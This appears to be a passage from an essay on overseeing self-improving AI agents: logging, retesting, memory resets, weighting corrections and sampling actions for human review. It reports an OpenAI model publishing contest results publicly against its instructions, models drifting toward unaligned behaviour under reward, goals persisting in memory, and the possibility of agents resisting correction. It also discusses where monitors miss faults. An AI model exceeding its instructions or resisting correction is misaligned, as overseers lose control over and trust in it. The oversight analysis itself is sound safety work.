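Cursor's two corrections are good evidence that people can correct a reward gradually. Both faults showed up in data that the developers could inspect, users usually reacted within an hour, and a bad edit is easy to undo. None of this holds for a beam that fails years after the drone classified it as sound. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) also found that initially aligned models moved towards unaligned behaviour as they gained experience of being rewarded for it, so an agent can get worse before anyone corrects the reward. Byrnes objects that a capable agent might also resist correction,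 which would make the problem worse.

Gradual correction also fails when an action cannot be undone. OpenAI's long-running model had instructions to post the results of a public research contest only on an internal channel, but it published them on the contest's website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This did little harm, but if the results had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have made them private again.

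Finally, Silver and Sutton claim that physical experience takes time, which may slow down AI self-improvement. A drug trial cannot finish overnight, however fast the agent thinks. But this limit applies only to learning that needs physical experience. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs needed none, and Cursor's agent learns from billions of tokens of real use in each cycle. Even physical experience accumulates quickly if many machines share it. One drone making ten flights a day needs almost three years to complete 10,000 flights, while a hundred drones with a shared memory need ten days. When consequences are slow to appear, people also wait longer to find out whether the agent was right.

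### What to record

An overseer needs to be able to trace the agent's actions back to what it had learned. For each action, the company can log the version of the weights, the memories the agent retrieved, the instructions in force and the result. For each memory, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording its source, who authorised it, when it expires and how to reverse it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) adds the memory's revision history and what happened when the agent reused the memory.

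LinkedIn already does part of this. According to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), its customer support agent keeps long-term knowledge only as numbered versions that have passed an evaluation and that staff can withdraw. This is evidence that companies can keep such records, but it does not measure how much harm the records prevent. The refund case gives a better reason to keep them, because the researchers used the logs to find the incident that changed the agent.

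### When to repeat tests and compare versions

The company should test new weights before every release, as Cursor does. Memories can change between releases, so the company also needs to test after a set number of new memories and after unusual events, such as a very high rating for a decision that broke a rule. There is little evidence about the best interval. Shao and colleagues tested every 10 rounds and Al-Tawaha and colleagues every 200 messages, which suited their experiments but may not suit a warehouse.

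Fixed tests should run on a copy of the agent that cannot save what it sees, or the tests will become part of its experience. There also need to be enough of them, because an agent that passes all 40 of 40 random tests could still fail 7% of the time. Adding cases that have caused trouble before makes a decline easier to detect. OpenAI found that improving its model on tests built from real incidents made it safer in use. Overseers have to decide which changes count as failures, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed way to distinguish goal drift from acceptable adaptation.

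Comparing the agent with an earlier copy on the same work shows whether the agent has changed or its work has. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on messages from the energy company Enron, dating from the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive. If the drone's wrong reports rise from 10 to 30 a month, and an earlier copy given the same scans makes 25, only 5 of the 20 extra errors are due to new experience.

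The company should keep the original release as well as the latest approved version for comparison. If it compares each update only with the previous one and tolerates a drop of half a percentage point, safety can fall by 10 points over 20 updates without any of them failing a check. At one update every five hours, this would take about four days.

Checking an agent's updates can block improvements as well as harmful changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut harmful saved updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports a better tradeoff for robots and other physical agents. Checked upgrades kept most of the benefit of unchecked ones with far fewer unsafe changes, while agents without upgrades soon stopped improving. Missing some improvements is easiest to justify for agents whose mistakes people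 cannot reverse.

### When to reset memory

If the agent fails a test that the earlier copy passes, the company can restore the last memory that passed. This keeps more useful experience than deleting everything. Letting memories expire is also sensible, since the design that kept only recent material had fewer violations, but an agent that forgets quickly may repeat old mistakes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit rules for writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories, and tests for the effects of outdated ones.

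A reset may not remove everything the agent learned. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that unwanted goals in memory could last through 100 unrelated sessions, and that removing the memory store reduced this carry-over but did not end it. The company should therefore repeat the failed test after a reset and look for other notes that the agent derived from the faulty one. For a long task, the equivalent of a reset is to start again with a short, checked summary instead of the full history. Menon and colleagues did not test this, but their results on inherited drift support it indirectly.

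### Keeping users' corrections

The company needs to store people's corrections separately so that a reset doesn't erase them. The agent also has to give a correction more weight than an ordinary memory. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' cases, a message corrected a postcode, but the assistant used the old one from its memory. Suppose the drone has 400 records of inspectors approving a route and one order to stop using it. If every record counts equally, the order makes up about a quarter of one percent of the evidence, when it should replace the old approvals.

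Experiments support parts of this approach. Arike and colleagues reduced drift by stating the goal more forcefully. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, unsafe choices in a set of customer cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same models made no unsafe choices without memories, so the instruction only partly solved the problem. None of these experiments compares ways of weighting corrections.

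The company also has to decide whose corrections count. A customer who gives a high rating for a refund has expressed a preference but has no authority to change the refund policy. *PersistBench* (2026) warns that memories can make assistants agree more with users' biases, which is another reason to store instructions separately from opinions. Each correction should have an author, a scope and, where appropriate, an end date. Without an end date, the drone may avoid an aisle for years because someone once closed it for repairs. If the drone has evidence that a correction is wrong, it should report the evidence and keep following the correction until someone with authority changes it.

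### Sampling a month of actions

Suppose the drone takes 50,000 actions a month, about 50 of them (1 in 1,000) faulty, and reviewers check 500 at random. The chance that they see none of the faulty actions is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. They would need to check about 3,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty action.

Reviewers can do better by looking where faults are likely. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the memories an assistant has retrieved before the assistant answers. In their tests, it caught 97% to 98% of the violations that memory caused, but roughly half or more of its warnings were false alarms. The drone's company could similarly flag actions that rely on new memories, follow a recent correction or are hard to undo.

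Suppose these rules flag 2,000 actions, including 40 of the 50 faulty ones. The table gives the chance that reviewers miss every faulty action, both in this case and if the flagged actions include none of the faulty ones.

| How reviewers choose 500 actions | Flags include 40 of the 50 faults | Flags include no faults |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 61% | 61% |
| 250 flagged and 250 unflagged | Under 1% | 77% |
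| All flagged | Under 0.01% | 100% |

The mixed sample is the safest choice, because nobody can be sure the flags cover every kind of fault. But it still provides little information about the unflagged actions. Even if all 250 unflagged actions in the sample are sound, the true fault rate among all unflagged actions could be as high as 1.2%, or about 570 faulty actions in the month.

These figures also assume that reviewers recognise a fault when they see one. If they recognise only half, because the drone acted on readings they cannot interpret, the chance of missing every fault rises to 78% with random sampling and about 7% with the mixed sample. Targeting still helps, but reviewers cannot find a kind of fault they never recognise, however many actions they check.

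Some faults appear only in a sequence of actions that each look acceptable on their own. If the 50,000 actions make up 1,000 flights, reviewers can check ten whole flights with the same effort as 500 single actions. But if 20 of the flights contain a bad sequence, ten random flights have only an 18% chance of including one.

OpenAI therefore added an automated monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause it for a person to review. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks that had gone wrong, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the replays could not reproduce the original conditions exactly. For the drone, such a monitor could select which flights people review in full, while inspectors continue to review a few random flights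 to find what the monitor misses.
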